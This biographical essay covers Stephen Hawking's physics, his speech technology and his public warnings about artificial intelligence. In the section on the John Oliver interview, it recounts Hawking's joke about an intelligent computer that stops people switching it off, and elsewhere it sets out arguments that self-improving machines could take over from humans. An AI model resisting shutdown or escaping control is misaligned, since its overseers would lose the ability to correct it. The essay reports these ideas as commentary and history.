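# Stephen Hawking: cosmologist and public voice on the risks of AI

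## Education, career and work on black holes

Stephen Hawking (1942–2018) was a physicist at the University of Cambridge who worked on black holes and the origin of the universe and wrote the bestseller *A Brief History of Time*. From 2014 until his death, he was also one of the best-known people warning that machines cleverer than humans could end the human race.

Hawking's expertise was in gravity. His fellow physicists Carr, Ellis and colleagues (2020) write in *Stephen William Hawking*, their memoir for the Royal Society, that his fame brought "exaggerated attention" to his comments on subjects where he had no special expertise, such as intelligent machines.

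### Career

Hawking went to University College, Oxford, at 17 to study physics, but he did not work hard at it. His final marks were on the border between a first-class and a second-class degree, so the examiners interviewed him. He told them he would go to Cambridge to do research if he got a first and stay in Oxford if he got a second, and they gave him a first.

Hawking arrived at Trinity Hall, Cambridge, in the autumn of 1962, hoping to study under the cosmologist Fred Hoyle. Hoyle could not take him on, so Dennis Sciama supervised him instead. Hawking had already noticed in his last year at Oxford that he was growing clumsy. In early 1963, shortly after his 21st birthday, doctors told him he had an incurable illness, which they later identified as amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a motor neurone disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. They expected him to live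 about two years, but his form of the disease progressed unusually slowly, and he lived another 55 years.

In June 1964, while still a student, Hawking objected at a Royal Society meeting that Hoyle's new theory of gravity produced infinities in an expanding universe. When Hoyle asked how he knew, Hawking answered, "Because I calculated it!" The calculation became the first chapter of his doctoral thesis, which Cambridge approved on 1 February 1966.

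Gonville and Caius College gave Hawking a research fellowship and remained his college for life. He worked at Cambridge's Institute of Theoretical Astronomy from 1968 and later moved to the department of applied mathematics and theoretical physics. The Royal Society elected him a fellow in 1974, when he was 32. In 1979 he became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics, the chair Isaac Newton once held, and he kept it until he reached retirement age in 2009. He then stayed at Cambridge as a director of research until he died on 14 March 2018.

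The illness changed how he did physics. He gradually lost the ability to write equations by hand in the early 1970s, and by 1975 he could not write them at all. An operation in 1985 took away what remained of his speech. Kip Thorne, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) and a close colleague, thought the disability had partly helped him. Unable to write out long calculations, Hawking learned to picture and manipulate shapes in his head, and much of his work on black holes was about the geometry of space and time.

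### Singularities

Einstein's theory of general relativity treats gravity as the curvature of space and time. By the 1960s physicists knew solutions of its equations in which a collapsing star, or an expanding universe traced back to its start, reaches a point of infinite density. These solutions assumed perfect symmetry, which real stars lack, so it was possible that in a real collapse the infalling matter would miss the centre and no such point would form.

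Roger Penrose ruled out that possibility for stars in 1965. He considered what he called a trapped surface, a closed surface where gravity is so strong that even outgoing light rays draw together. He proved that once such a surface forms, any collapsing star, symmetrical or not, must produce a singularity, a place where general relativity breaks down.

Hawking saw that an expanding universe is like a collapse in reverse. On a large enough scale it contains trapped surfaces turned backwards in time, so Penrose's argument implies a singularity in the past. Hawking's first version of this argument, also from 1965, covered only universes of infinite extent. Over the next two years he developed new mathematics to remove that restriction, and in 1970 he and Penrose published a theorem that covered both collapsing stars and the beginning of the universe.

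The theorem still needs an assumption about matter, the strong energy condition, which in effect requires that gravity always attracts. This assumption looked safer in 1970 than it does today, because most cosmologists now think the early universe went through inflation, a burst of accelerating expansion that violates the condition. Hawking never took the singularity as a literal description of the beginning. In a 1966 prize essay, he wrote that general relativity "probably does break down" there, once quantum effects on gravity become important.

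### From horizon area to temperature

Hawking's next results concerned the event horizon, the boundary of a black hole. According to general relativity, nothing inside it can escape. In 1971 he proved that the total area of event horizons never shrinks. If two black holes with horizon areas A₁ and A₂ merge, the new black hole's horizon has an area of at least A₁ + A₂.

The proof is based on the paths of the light rays that make up the horizon, which only just fail to escape. If the horizon's area were shrinking, neighbouring rays would be converging. Ordinary matter can only bend them closer together, so they would eventually cross and leave the horizon. But a ray on the horizon never leaves it, so the rays cannot be converging and the area cannot decrease.

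Hawking's area theorem, under which the total horizon area of black holes cannot decrease, limits how much energy a collision can release. For a black hole that does not spin, the area is proportional to the square of the mass. When two such holes of mass m merge, the mass M of the resulting hole must satisfy M² ≥ 2m², so M is at least √2 m. Gravitational waves can therefore carry off at most (2 − √2)mc², or about 29% of the initial energy. For spinning holes the limit is 50%.

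The area of a black hole's horizon could only grow, which reminded physicists of entropy, the measure of disorder, which never falls in a closed system. In 1973 Hawking, James Bardeen and Brandon Carter wrote down laws of black hole mechanics that parallel the laws of thermodynamics. In these laws, area plays the role of entropy, and surface gravity, the strength of the pull at the horizon, plays the role of temperature. Jacob Bekenstein had gone further the year before, proposing that the area really is a measure of the hole's entropy.

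Hawking did not believe Bekenstein's idea that black holes have entropy. Anything with entropy has a temperature and therefore gives off radiation, but black holes were thought to give off nothing. Bekenstein had not suggested otherwise, and Hawking (1975) later explained in *Particle Creation by Black Holes* why the idea ran into trouble without emission. A black hole surrounded by radiation colder than itself would absorb the radiation and emit none. Cold radiation carries a lot of entropy for its energy, more than the hole would gain by absorbing it, so the total entropy would go down.

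In September 1973 Hawking met the Soviet physicists Yakov Zel'dovich and Alexei Starobinsky at a conference in Kraków, where they told him that a spinning black hole should emit particles and slow down. He did the calculation himself and found a few months later that every black hole emits particles, including those that do not spin. He first assumed he had made a mistake, but he became convinced because the spectrum exactly matched that of an ordinary hot body. He announced the result in February 1974, and *Nature* published it on 1 March as a two-page letter, *Black hole explosions* (1974).

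The effect, now called Hawking radiation, comes from the way quantum theory defines empty space. A quantum field fills all of space, and particles are vibrations of it. To count particles, a physicist has to sort the field's waves into positive and negative frequencies, and the sorting depends on how one measures time. There is a clear way to sort them before a star collapses, and another long afterwards for an observer far from the black hole. The two sortings disagree because the collapse enormously stretches the waves that escaped just before the horizon formed. The distant observer therefore finds particles in a state that was empty before the collapse.

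Popular accounts of Hawking radiation usually describe a pair of particles appearing beside the horizon. One falls in with negative energy, and the other escapes. Hawking used this picture too, but he warned in his 1975 paper that it was "heuristic only" and that the real justification was the mathematics.

For a black hole that does not spin, the temperature is

T = ħc³ / (8πGMk_B)

Here T is the temperature in kelvin; ħ is the reduced Planck constant, which sets the scale of quantum effects; c is the speed of light; G is Newton's gravitational constant; M is the mass of the black hole; and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. The temperature depends only on M, which is in the denominator, so heavier black holes are colder. Hawking's memorial stone in Westminster Abbey carries this equation.

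For a black hole of one solar mass, 1.99 × 10³⁰ kg, the numerator is 2.84 × 10⁻⁹ and the denominator is 0.046 in SI units, so T is about 6 × 10⁻⁸ K. Radiation left over from the Big Bang keeps space at 2.7 K, more than 40 million times hotter than the black hole. A black hole of this mass therefore absorbs far more radiation than it emits, and at present it is growing. To be warmer than space today, a black hole would need a mass below about 4.5 × 10²² kg, about three-fifths of the Moon's.

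A black hole that loses energy also loses mass and gets hotter, so it radiates faster. A hot body radiates power in proportion to its area times the fourth power of its temperature. A black hole's area is proportional to M², where M is its mass, and its temperature is proportional to 1/M, so its power is proportional to M² × 1/M⁴, or 1/M². Dividing the mass by this rate of loss gives a lifetime proportional to M³, so a hole with twice the mass lasts eight times as long.

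Carr and colleagues estimate that a black hole of one solar mass would last about 10⁶⁷ years, and one of 10¹⁵ grams, the mass of a small mountain, about 10¹⁰ years, roughly the age of the universe. Lifetime scales only approximately with the cube of mass across so wide a range, since a small hot hole also emits kinds of particle that a large cold one cannot. Stars do not collapse into holes as small as 10¹⁵ grams, but Hawking had suggested in 1971 that some might have formed in the dense early universe. Any light enough would by now have ended in a burst of gamma rays. He called this "a fairly small explosion by astronomical standards" and compared it to a million one-megaton hydrogen bombs, in a passage that Live Science's *Science history* quotes. Astronomers have found no definite sign of such holes.

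The horizon of an evaporating black hole shrinks, which the area theorem seems to rule out. However, the theorem assumes that light rays never meet negative energy, which guarantees that the rays only bend inwards. Ordinary matter satisfies this assumption, but quantum fields can violate it. In Hawking's calculation, negative energy flows into the hole and balances the positive energy that escapes, so the theorem's proof does not apply and the horizon's area can decrease.

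A broader law takes its place, under which the combined entropy of a black hole and its radiation never decreases. As the hole evaporates, its own entropy drops, but the radiation carries away at least as much. The radiation also fixed the size of Bekenstein's entropy at S = k_B c³A/(4Għ), where A is the horizon area. For a solar-mass hole, this is around 10⁷⁷ k_B.

### The information paradox

A settled black hole has only three properties: mass, spin and electric charge. Two very different stars could therefore leave identical holes, and by Hawking's calculation identical holes give off identical heat. Once they had evaporated, nobody could work out, even in principle, which hole had come from which star. This contradicts quantum mechanics, in which the complete final state of a closed system always determines its initial state. In 1976 Hawking concluded that quantum mechanics needed changing.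 He was in a minority, but Flanagan, in *Recent developments in the information loss paradox*, cites a poll at a 1993 conference in which 32% of those present thought that the information was lost.

In 1997 Hawking and Thorne bet another Caltech physicist, John Preskill, an encyclopedia of the winner's choice that black holes destroy information. Hawking publicly changed his mind at a conference in Dublin in 2004 and gave his argument the next year in *Information Loss in Black Holes*. Calculations in quantum gravity add up contributions from every possible geometry of space and time. Hawking argued that the geometries without a permanent black hole preserve information, while those with one contribute nothing that depends on the initial state. Carr and colleagues give more credit for the change to Juan Maldacena, who had found that gravity in one kind of model universe is equivalent to an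 ordinary quantum theory on that universe's boundary. Ordinary quantum theories do not lose information, so gravity in that universe should not either.

None of this explains how the information gets out, or which step of the 1976 argument was wrong. In his last years Hawking worked with Malcolm Perry and Andrew Strominger on "soft hair", faint extra features of a horizon that might store a record of what fell in. Even Perry and his fellow memoirists do not call it a solution. Physicists still disagree about whether to accept the 1976 conclusion or challenge its assumptions, according to *How the black-to-white hole scenario resolves the information loss paradox* (2024). Hawking also lost bets that the object Cygnus X-1 was not a black hole and that nobody would find the Higgs boson.

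### The no-boundary proposal

The singularity theorems implied that the universe had a beginning that general relativity could not describe. Hawking sketched a way around this problem at a Vatican conference in 1981 and worked it out with James Hartle in 1983. They multiplied time by the square root of −1, so that it enters the equations as a direction in space does. The earliest universe then becomes a smooth four-dimensional shape without a first moment, much as the Earth's surface has no edge at the South Pole. Hartle and Hawking used such shapes to build a "wave function of the universe", which gives the probability of each state that space could be in.

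Hawking considered the no-boundary proposal his best work, but there is little evidence for it. Taken alone, it strongly favours a universe with very little inflation. Hawking and his collaborators derived a long period of inflation from it only by counting the places where observers could arise, which are more numerous in a large universe.

### What observation has tested

The area theorem now has good support. On 14 January 2025 the two detectors of LIGO, an American observatory for gravitational waves, picked up the clearest signal that they had yet recorded, from the merger of two black holes. Its name is GW250114, after the date. According to Abac, Abouelfettouh and colleagues (2025), in *GW250114*, holes of 33.6 and 32.2 solar masses formed one of 62.7. About 3 solar masses, less than 5% of the total, went into gravitational waves, which is well inside Hawking's limit. Caltech's *Ten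 years later, LIGO is a black hole hunting machine* (2025) puts the total horizon area at 240,000 square kilometres before the merger and about 400,000 after it. (The published masses and final spin, put into the standard formula, give roughly 237,000 and 373,000.)

The team cut the signal in two and discarded the loudest part, around the merger, because any fit of general relativity to the whole signal obeys the area theorem automatically and so could not test it. They worked out the starting areas from the waves the holes gave off as they circled each other, and the final area from the way the new hole rang afterwards, like a struck bell. The final area was larger at a significance of 4.4 sigma, or about 99.999% confidence. An earlier test, on the first gravitational waves that LIGO detected in 2015, had reached 95%. The method still relies on general relativity to turn each part of the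 signal into an area, so it would detect a violation during the merger more readily than a fault in the theory's whole account of black holes. Thorne recalled that Hawking phoned him after hearing about the 2015 detection to ask whether LIGO could test the theorem.

Nobody has observed Hawking radiation from a real black hole, and nobody expects to soon, because the known black holes are much colder than the space around them. Most experts accept the prediction anyway, because several independent derivations lead to the same temperature. Experimenters have turned to laboratory stand-ins for black holes, in which part of a medium flows faster than waves travel through it. Waves in that part cannot travel back upstream, and the point where the two speeds match acts as a horizon.

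Procopio, Aguero-Santacruz and colleagues (2026), in *Backreaction of stimulated Hawking radiation in an optical analogue*, built a horizon of this kind in 7 millimetres of optical fibre. An intense laser pulse slightly changes the speed of light in the glass as it passes. Relative to the pulse, the glass streams by, and weaker probe light gets caught at the pulse's edge. The team counted ultraviolet photons that correspond to the negative-energy partners in Hawking's picture. They also found signs that the process alters the pulse, as radiation should alter a black hole, though they could not exclude other optical effects as the cause. They had to trigger the radiation with the probe light, whereas a black hole should radiate spontaneously. Experiments like this support Hawking's mathematics of waves at a horizon, but they cannot establish that gravity behaves the same way.

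Astronomers may already have evidence of an effect related to Hawking radiation. In 1977 Hawking and Gary Gibbons showed that a universe in rapid, accelerating expansion has a horizon with its own temperature. Five years later Hawking proposed that quantum fluctuations from this source seeded the galaxies during inflation. He did not know that Viatcheslav Mukhanov and Gennady Chibisov had reached a similar result in the Soviet Union in 1981. Satellite maps of the radiation left over from the Big Bang fit the pattern these calculations predict. Inflation should also have produced gravitational waves, which Carr and colleagues consider the best remaining chance of detecting Hawking radiation in any form.

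## A Brief History of Time and the speech system

In 1982 Hawking began planning a book to explain this physics to people with no training in it. He could start from the lectures he had given at Harvard that year, and he needed money. In the biography *Stephen Hawking*, White (2002) writes that Hawking wanted to pay for his daughter's education and his own nursing, and that he could not get life insurance to protect his family.

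### Writing the book

Simon Mitton, an editor at Cambridge University Press, found the first sample far too technical and warned Hawking that "every equation will halve your sales". Hawking kept one, E = mc². He later asked for an appendix to hold the others, but his editor said "It would terrify people!" and refused.

Cambridge University Press offered Hawking an advance of £10,000, its largest to that point. But he wanted the book sold at airport bookstalls, and before he signed, the New York agent Al Zuckerman persuaded him to let American publishers bid. Bantam, which was strong in the mass market, won with a bid of $250,000 for the US and Canadian rights alone.

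Bantam's editor, Peter Guzzardi, was not a scientist, and he wrote to Hawking about whatever he could not follow. Zuckerman guessed that Guzzardi wrote two or three pages of letters for each page of the manuscript. Zuckerman had suggested bringing in a professional writer, but Hawking wanted the book to be all his own. He did accept Guzzardi's change of title, from *A Short History of Time* to *A Brief History of Time*.

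The book begins with older pictures of the universe, from Aristotle to Newton, then covers relativity, the expanding universe, quantum theory, black holes and the no-boundary proposal. It ends with the search for a single theory of all physics. In *Stephen Hawking*, published in the magazine *Prospect* ten years later, Hawking (1998) explained that earlier popular books had not really addressed the questions that drew him to cosmology, such as how the world began. He thought most people could understand the basic ideas without equations.

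Hawking had a first draft of *A Brief History of Time* by the end of 1984. In August 1985 he was revising it in Geneva when he caught pneumonia, and doctors put him on a ventilator. According to Wood's *History of Professor Hawking's voice synthesizer*, they asked his wife, Jane, whether to end his life support, and she refused. Surgeons then performed a tracheotomy, an operation that opens the windpipe through the neck. It let him breathe but took away his speech.

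Hawking's speech had been failing for years. Only his family and people who worked closely with him could follow it, so he dictated his writing to a secretary and had an assistant deliver his lectures. After the operation, he had to spell out words by raising his eyebrows when somebody pointed to the right letter on a card. He joked that *A Brief History of Time* would have taken "until the next millennium" at that rate. A computer system that arrived late in 1985 let him finish the revisions.

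### Sales and fame

Bantam published the book in the United States in spring 1988, with a cautious first printing of 40,000. Within days an editor noticed that two pictures were in the wrong places. Staff phoned the larger bookshops to recall the copies, but none were left. Hawking said the book spent 237 weeks on the *Sunday Times* bestseller list, while White gave the figure as 234. Time (2011) gave total sales as 10 million, though figures as high as 25 million also circulate.

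Many buyers of *A Brief History of Time* may not have read it. In late 1988 John Maddox, the editor of *Nature*, asked about twenty people in California about the book. All of them had heard of it and three owned a copy, but none had read it yet. Hawking answered such doubts by pointing to the hundreds of people who wrote to him or stopped him in the street, often with detailed questions. Some physicists complained that he had mixed accepted results with his own speculations without telling lay readers which were which.

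The book made him a celebrity. Fans in Chicago started a club and sold T-shirts. He had so many interview requests that he could choose among them, and he asked for one with the *Sunday Mirror*, a tabloid, to reach people who did not read about science. He later played himself in *Star Trek* and *The Simpsons*. By 1998 he had lectured at the White House and told President Clinton that cancelling a large particle accelerator was short-sighted. In 2011 he wrote the foreword to the *World Report on Disability*.

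Hawking accepted that his disability had helped to sell the book, though he thought public interest in the subject mattered more. The American cover showed him in his wheelchair against a background of stars. One reviewer called this exploitative. Guzzardi was offended and said nobody could exploit Hawking. Hawking disliked the photograph but had no say in its use.

### Writing with one switch

After 1985 Hawking could speak only by writing sentences on a computer and having a separate speech synthesizer read them aloud.

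The writing program, Equalizer, came from Walt Woltosz, a Californian software developer who had made it for his disabled mother-in-law. It worked by scanning, in which the computer highlights the options on a screen in turn and the user presses a single switch when the highlight reaches the right one.

Scanning goes faster if the computer highlights whole rows first. Suppose a screen shows 30 characters in five rows of six. The highlight moves down the rows until the user presses the switch, then along the chosen row until the next press. It reaches any character in at most 11 steps, compared with up to 30 if it went through them one by one, though with both methods the user spends most of the time waiting.

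Equalizer offered a menu of about 3,000 whole words as well. Hawking squeezed a switch in his hand to pick each word, building a sentence on the screen before sending it to the synthesizer. He could also call up sentences he had stored. David Mason, the husband of one of his nurses, fitted the equipment to Hawking's wheelchair so that he could speak wherever he went.

White puts Hawking's speaking speed at about 10 words a minute. Wood, who looked after the equipment in Hawking's last years, puts it at 10 to 15. Ordinary conversation is around 150 words a minute. Still, Hawking could now lecture without an interpreter, and strangers could understand him.

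As his hand weakened, Hawking moved in the mid-2000s to a sensor mounted on his glasses. It shone a faint infrared beam at his cheek and measured the reflection. Tensing his cheek muscle changed the reflection, which the computer treated as a press of the switch. The scanning worked as before.

His speed kept falling. TechCentral.ie's *Intel, SwiftKey upgrade Stephen Hawking’s communication technology* reports that he wrote 15 words a minute with a thumb switch before 2008, and one or two a minute with the cheek sensor by 2013. The decline may have started earlier. Travis Bonifield, an Intel engineer who began working with Hawking in the early 2000s, told his colleague Kelton in 2012 that when he first met Hawking, Hawking was typing about one word a minute with his thumb.

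### The voice

Intel supplied Hawking's computers from 1997, but his synthesized voice predated them. Dennis Klatt, a speech scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, built a mathematical model of speech from measurements and recordings of himself. Speech Plus, a Californian company, developed the model into a circuit board that it sold mainly for telephone systems. One chip on the board turned written English into a code for sounds, and another turned the code into sound waves. The first chip was an Intel processor, which was Intel's only contribution to the original voice.

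Hawking refused to give up the voice. When Speech Plus gave him a newer board in 1988, he had the company put the 1986 program back into it. In 1996 a later owner of the technology sent him a sample of a fuller, faster version, which he also rejected, according to The Week's *Saving Stephen Hawking's voice*. Bell reports in *Stephen Hawking's Eternal Voice* that Hawking explained in 2006 that he had come to identify with the voice and had heard none he preferred.

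By then nobody made the boards any more, and his were wearing out. Arizona State University's *Giving voice to genius* describes a software imitation that Intel engineers produced for him to use on flights. For everyday use, he turned down several modern copies that other people found convincing.

The copy Hawking accepted came from a small group in Cambridge. Peter Benie explains in *Professor Hawking's Voice* that they wrote software to imitate the board's chips, so that the old program could run on it unchanged. One sound came out wrong until they found that the program stored on one of the boards had decayed. They installed the copy on his wheelchair on 26 January 2018. He wrote "I love it" and used it in private until he died seven weeks later.

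### Intel, ACAT and SwiftKey

Intel became involved in 1997, when its co-founder Gordon Moore met Hawking at a conference, noticed that Hawking's computer ran on a rival's processor and offered to replace it. The company then built Hawking a new computer about every two years. In 2011 Hawking wrote to Moore, "My speech input is very, very slow these days," and asked for help.

A team under Lama Nachman at Intel's research labs spent three years on the problem. They considered reading his brain signals through scalp sensors, but the sensors could not pick up what they needed. A gaze-tracking system failed because his eyelids drooped. Hawking also did not want a new system, Nachman told Scientific American (*Intel Upgrades Stephen Hawking's Portal to the World*), so the team kept the cheek sensor and the voice and rewrote the software that connected them, calling it the Assistive Context-Aware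 Toolkit, or ACAT.

Part of the saving came from menus that changed with the task. To search the web, Hawking had been leaving his writing window, moving a mouse pointer to the browser and then to the search bar, and typing his query. ACAT did the first steps for him. In Microsoft Word, it offered the commands he used most, such as opening or saving a document, as single choices. Tasks that had taken up to 15 steps now took five or fewer.

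The rest came from word prediction, which guesses the next letters or words from what a person has written before. SwiftKey, a London company that made phone keyboards, supplied it. The Next Web's *Professor Stephen Hawking’s speedy new Intel speech system is built on SwiftKey* (2014) reports that the company trained a model on Hawking's own emails, speeches and books. After "black", for example, the model would suggest "hole", and he could select the whole word at once instead of scanning for four letters.

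Intel (2014) announced that Hawking now typed twice as fast, did common tasks at least ten times faster, and had to type less than 20% of all characters. Intel did not explain in the announcement how it had measured these figures. Typing so few of the characters could still only double his speed, because he had to read the suggestions and wait for the highlight to reach the one he wanted, and his old software had already offered him some whole words.

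Intel showed ACAT in London on 2 December 2014. Hawking's reply to a BBC question about the new system became his best-known warning about AI.

### ACAT since 2015

Intel released ACAT's full source code in August 2015 so that anyone could adapt it (Physics Today, *Intel releases software behind Stephen Hawking’s talking computer*, 2015). The public version used the computer's standard voice instead of Hawking's and a free prediction program instead of SwiftKey's. An ordinary webcam could detect a cheek twitch or a raised eyebrow.

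Later versions focused on conversation. Version 2.0 added language models that suggest whole sentences, and version 3.0 accepted brain signals from a headset, for people who cannot reliably move any muscle. Both versions dropped the mouse control and task menus that had helped Hawking use other programs, according to the feature list in Intel's *Assistive Context-Aware Toolkit (ACAT)*.

Development has continued slowly. The only change in version 3.13, from May 2025, was a security fix. Intel's *ACAT 4.0.0 Developer Preview 1* (2025), a test release for programmers that the company posted in April 2026, supports a cheaper ready-made headset, takes up less of the screen so that people can use other programs too, and has the beginnings of a Spanish version. ACAT was still free and publicly available in August 2026, but it runs only on Windows.

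The fastest systems now read signals from inside the brain. Brown University's *Brain computer interface enables rapid communication for two people with paralysis* (2026) describes a trial in which two people, one with advanced ALS, typed at home by attempting finger movements. One participant reached 22 words a minute, with errors in 1.6% of words. UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026) reports on another study, in which a man with ALS used an implant at home to speak and work without researchers present. Both systems require brain surgery, whereas ACAT can work with a switch or a webcam.

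### Prepared answers and stored text

Hawking's typing speed affects how to read his quotations. A written answer of 110 words, about a paragraph, would have taken him a little over seven minutes at 15 words a minute, 55 minutes at two words a minute, and an hour and 50 minutes at one. These times don't include thinking or corrections.

Live conversation was hard even at the earlier speeds. In Australian Book Review's *My Brief History*, an interviewer remembered waiting two or three minutes for each sentence in 1989. Hawking therefore prepared most of his public statements in advance. For a lecture, he tried out and polished saved text, then sent it to the synthesizer one sentence at a time. According to UPI, he took weeks to answer questions from Reddit users in 2015.

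Composing a sentence took Hawking so much work that the result is good evidence of what he meant to say. Sentences he repeated in several speeches are harder to interpret, because he could reuse saved text with almost no effort. The repetition may only mean that he had settled on the wording once. SwiftKey's model may have made repetition more likely after 2014, since a program trained on his old speeches would tend to suggest his old phrases.

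His short replies to live questions need to be read more carefully. At one word a minute, a ten-word qualification took him ten minutes, so he had a strong reason to leave it out.

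## How he came to warn about AI, 1998 to 2014

Hawking's best-known warning about AI dates from December 2014, but he had set out most of the argument in public 16 years earlier.

### The White House lecture

In 1998 Hawking lectured to President Clinton and the First Lady on science over the next thousand years. In his text, *Science in the Next Millennium*, he objected to science fiction like *Star Trek*, in which society has stopped developing and people are much the same as today. He expected both living things and machines to keep getting more complex.

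He measured the complexity of DNA in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. He estimated that evolution added about one bit every hundred years for the first two billion years, and about one bit a year over the last few million years. Genetic engineering would be far quicker. Hawking did not advocate using it on humans, but he thought somebody would. He also thought people would need greater complexity "if biological systems are to keep ahead of electronic ones".

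In 1998, Hawking thought computers were no threat because they were less complex than an earthworm's brain. But he expected them to improve according to Moore's law, the observation by Intel's Gordon Moore that computer chips improve by regular doublings. Hawking described it as a doubling of speed and complexity every 18 months, and expected it to hold until computers were about as complex as human brains. He argued that if complicated molecules can make humans intelligent, equally complicated circuits can make computers act intelligently, and that intelligent computers could then presumably design better ones.

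Hawking did not present any of this as a danger. The disasters he mentioned that evening were nuclear war and a slide into barbarism, and he expected "not much" of the growth in complexity to happen within a hundred years. That timetable is hard to reconcile with his own figures. A computer a million times less complex than a brain would catch up after 20 doublings, which take 30 years. To take a century, it would have to start about 10²⁰ times less complex. He may have expected intelligence to arrive long after complexity, but he did not say so.

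### The 2001 interviews

In 2001 the German magazine *Focus* asked Hawking what was more likely to succeed mankind, robots with superior artificial intelligence or a genetically engineered super race. English-language news reports soon claimed he had recommended genetic engineering to stop machines from taking over the world. KurzweilAI.net, a website about future technology, repeated the story, then asked Hawking for his original words, which Angelica (2001) published in *Hawking misquoted on computers taking over*.

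Translation from English into German and back had distorted Hawking's words. He had written that genetic engineering would improve the human race, but slowly, because it takes about 18 years to see the effect of a change to the genetic code. Computers, he wrote, double their speed and memory every 18 months, so there was a real danger that they would develop intelligence and take over. He urgently wanted direct connections between brains and computers, so that computers would add to human intelligence instead of opposing it.

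In *Hawking*, the blogger intuitivefred888 (2012) copied out the version that the news site ZDNet ran. The comparison in that version begins "In contrast with our intellect", which loses Hawking's point that genetic engineering is slow. In this version, Hawking recommends genetic engineering "if we want biological systems to remain superior to electronic ones".

Ray Kurzweil, the inventor behind the website, had replied to the translated version in *Response to Stephen Hawking* (Kurzweil, 2001). He objected that engineering people through the birth cycle "would be absurdly slow", which was Hawking's own point, but agreed about connecting brains to computers. The translators may not have invented everything, though. The ZDNet line about biological systems is very close to the sentence in the White House lecture, so Hawking may have said something similar elsewhere in the interview.

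The *Daily Telegraph* printed Hawking's answer nearly word for word in October, when Highfield (2001) asked him about genetically modified humans in *Roger Highfield talks to Stephen Hawking about life, the universe and everything*. In three years, a development he had mostly placed beyond the next century had become a "real danger" that called for urgent work. He did not explain the change in either answer.

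### The 2014 article

By spring 2014 Hawking was on the advisory board of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), a Cambridge institute that studies threats to humanity's survival. Moss (2014) listed him alongside Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The three had just published an article about AI with Frank Wilczek, an MIT physicist and Nobel laureate.

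Hawking, Russell and colleagues (2014) tied their article on AI to the release of *Transcendence*, a Hollywood film about superhuman machine intelligence. A first version was circulating by late April, when Wei quoted it in *We should take Skynet seriously*. The better-known version, *Transcendence Looks at the Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, appeared in the *Independent* on 1 May.

They wrote that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". Creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might help end war, disease and poverty, but it might also be the last "unless we learn how to avoid the risks". They expected autonomous weapons first, then economic upheaval. In the longer run, they argued, machines could surpass people, because no physical law prevents particles from computing better than they do in a human brain.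 Such machines might then repeatedly improve their own design, an idea they traced to the mathematician Irving Good in 1965. The short-term effects of AI would depend on who controlled it, and the long-term effects on "whether it can be controlled at all".

Their practical complaint was that hardly anybody was working on the problem. They argued that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, people would not just tell them to call on arrival. Yet Hawking and his colleagues found little serious research on AI risk outside four nonprofit institutes, which they named. Three of the four writers advised one of these, CSER, and Tegmark was then setting up another, the Future of Life Institute. The *Independent*'s biographical notes on the writers mentioned neither connection.

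The *Independent* put Hawking's name alone in the headline, but the article was probably not his idea. The Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2014) guessed from its style and content that Tegmark had started it and done the writing. Tegmark (2017) partly confirms this in *Life 3.0*, where he describes the article as the Future of Life Institute's first project, one of several that came out of brainstorming meetings at his house. His description doesn't establish who wrote which sentences. Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?* treats Hawking's warnings in general as a response to Tegmark's initiative, but that cannot fully explain them, given what Hawking had said in 1998 and 2001.

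The four had called AI "potentially the best or worst thing to happen to humanity in history". The next day's *Daily Mail* headline mentioned only the worst possibility, and Tegmark later cited the headline as an example of "classic robot alarmism".

### The John Oliver interview and the BBC

On 15 June the comedian John Oliver interviewed Hawking on the HBO programme *Last Week Tonight* and asked whether robots would destroy humanity. According to the transcript of HBO's *Stephen Hawking Extended Interview*, Hawking replied that AI "could be a real danger in the not-too-distant future", since it could improve itself and "outsmart us all". When Oliver asked why he could not just unplug the robot, Hawking told a story in which scientists ask an intelligent computer whether there is a God. The computer replies, "There is now," and a bolt of lightning strikes the plug so that nobody can turn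 it off.

The December warning came at the launch of his new speech software. BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind* reports that he was answering a question about the software, whose word prediction was a simple kind of AI. He said that the primitive AI of the time had proved very useful, but that "the development of full artificial intelligence could spell the end of the human race". By full artificial intelligence he meant human-level AI, which can match people at all kinds of mental work. He expected such a machine to start improving its own design without human help, "at an ever increasing rate". People evolve too slowly to keep up, he said, so they "couldn't compete, and would be superseded".

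He also spoke to the *Financial Times*, and much of what he told the paper was old. In Financial Times' *Hawking warns on rise of the machines*, the phrases about outsmarting "us all" and a danger in the "not-too-distant future" match his reply to Oliver. Another passage largely repeats his answer from 2001:

| | *Focus* and *Telegraph*, 2001 | *Financial Times*, 2014 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetic engineering | Will improve the human race, but takes about 18 years to show results | The same |
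| Computers | "double their speed and memories every 18 months" | "double their speed and memory capacity every 18 months" |
| The danger | "computers will develop intelligence and take over" | "computers develop intelligence and take over" |
| What comes next | People urgently need direct connections between brain and computer | Humans "couldn't compete, and would be superseded" |

Only the last row shows a real change. Instead of the brain connections, the newspaper has the sentence that Hawking also gave the BBC. The only remedy the newspaper quotes is settling other planets, which he offered as insurance against all kinds of disasters. He may simply have reused saved text.

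### Whether machines can match brains

The BBC answer is short, but it contains an argument:

1. Machines can match human brains.
2. A machine that did so would redesign itself ever faster.
3. Humans change only slowly, through biological evolution.
4. So humans could not compete, and machines would supersede them.

Hawking had argued for the first premise in 1998, saying that brains are matter and other matter could do the same work. He did not defend it to the BBC. If the argument is right, a machine as capable as a brain is possible, but it does not follow that anyone knows how to build one or when someone will.

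Some AI researchers rejected even the possibility. Mark Bishop of Goldsmiths, University of London, answered Hawking in *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence*, arguing that computers lack understanding, consciousness and mathematical insight. The first two objections do not affect Hawking's argument, because a machine that designs better machines is just as much of a rival whether or not it has any inner experience. The third would matter, because it concerns what a machine can do. Bishop took it from Roger Penrose, Hawking's collaborator on singularities, who held that mathematicians reach some proofs through a kind of thinking that no computer program can reproduce. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, used its model Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An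 Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mathematical insight therefore no longer looks like much of a practical barrier.

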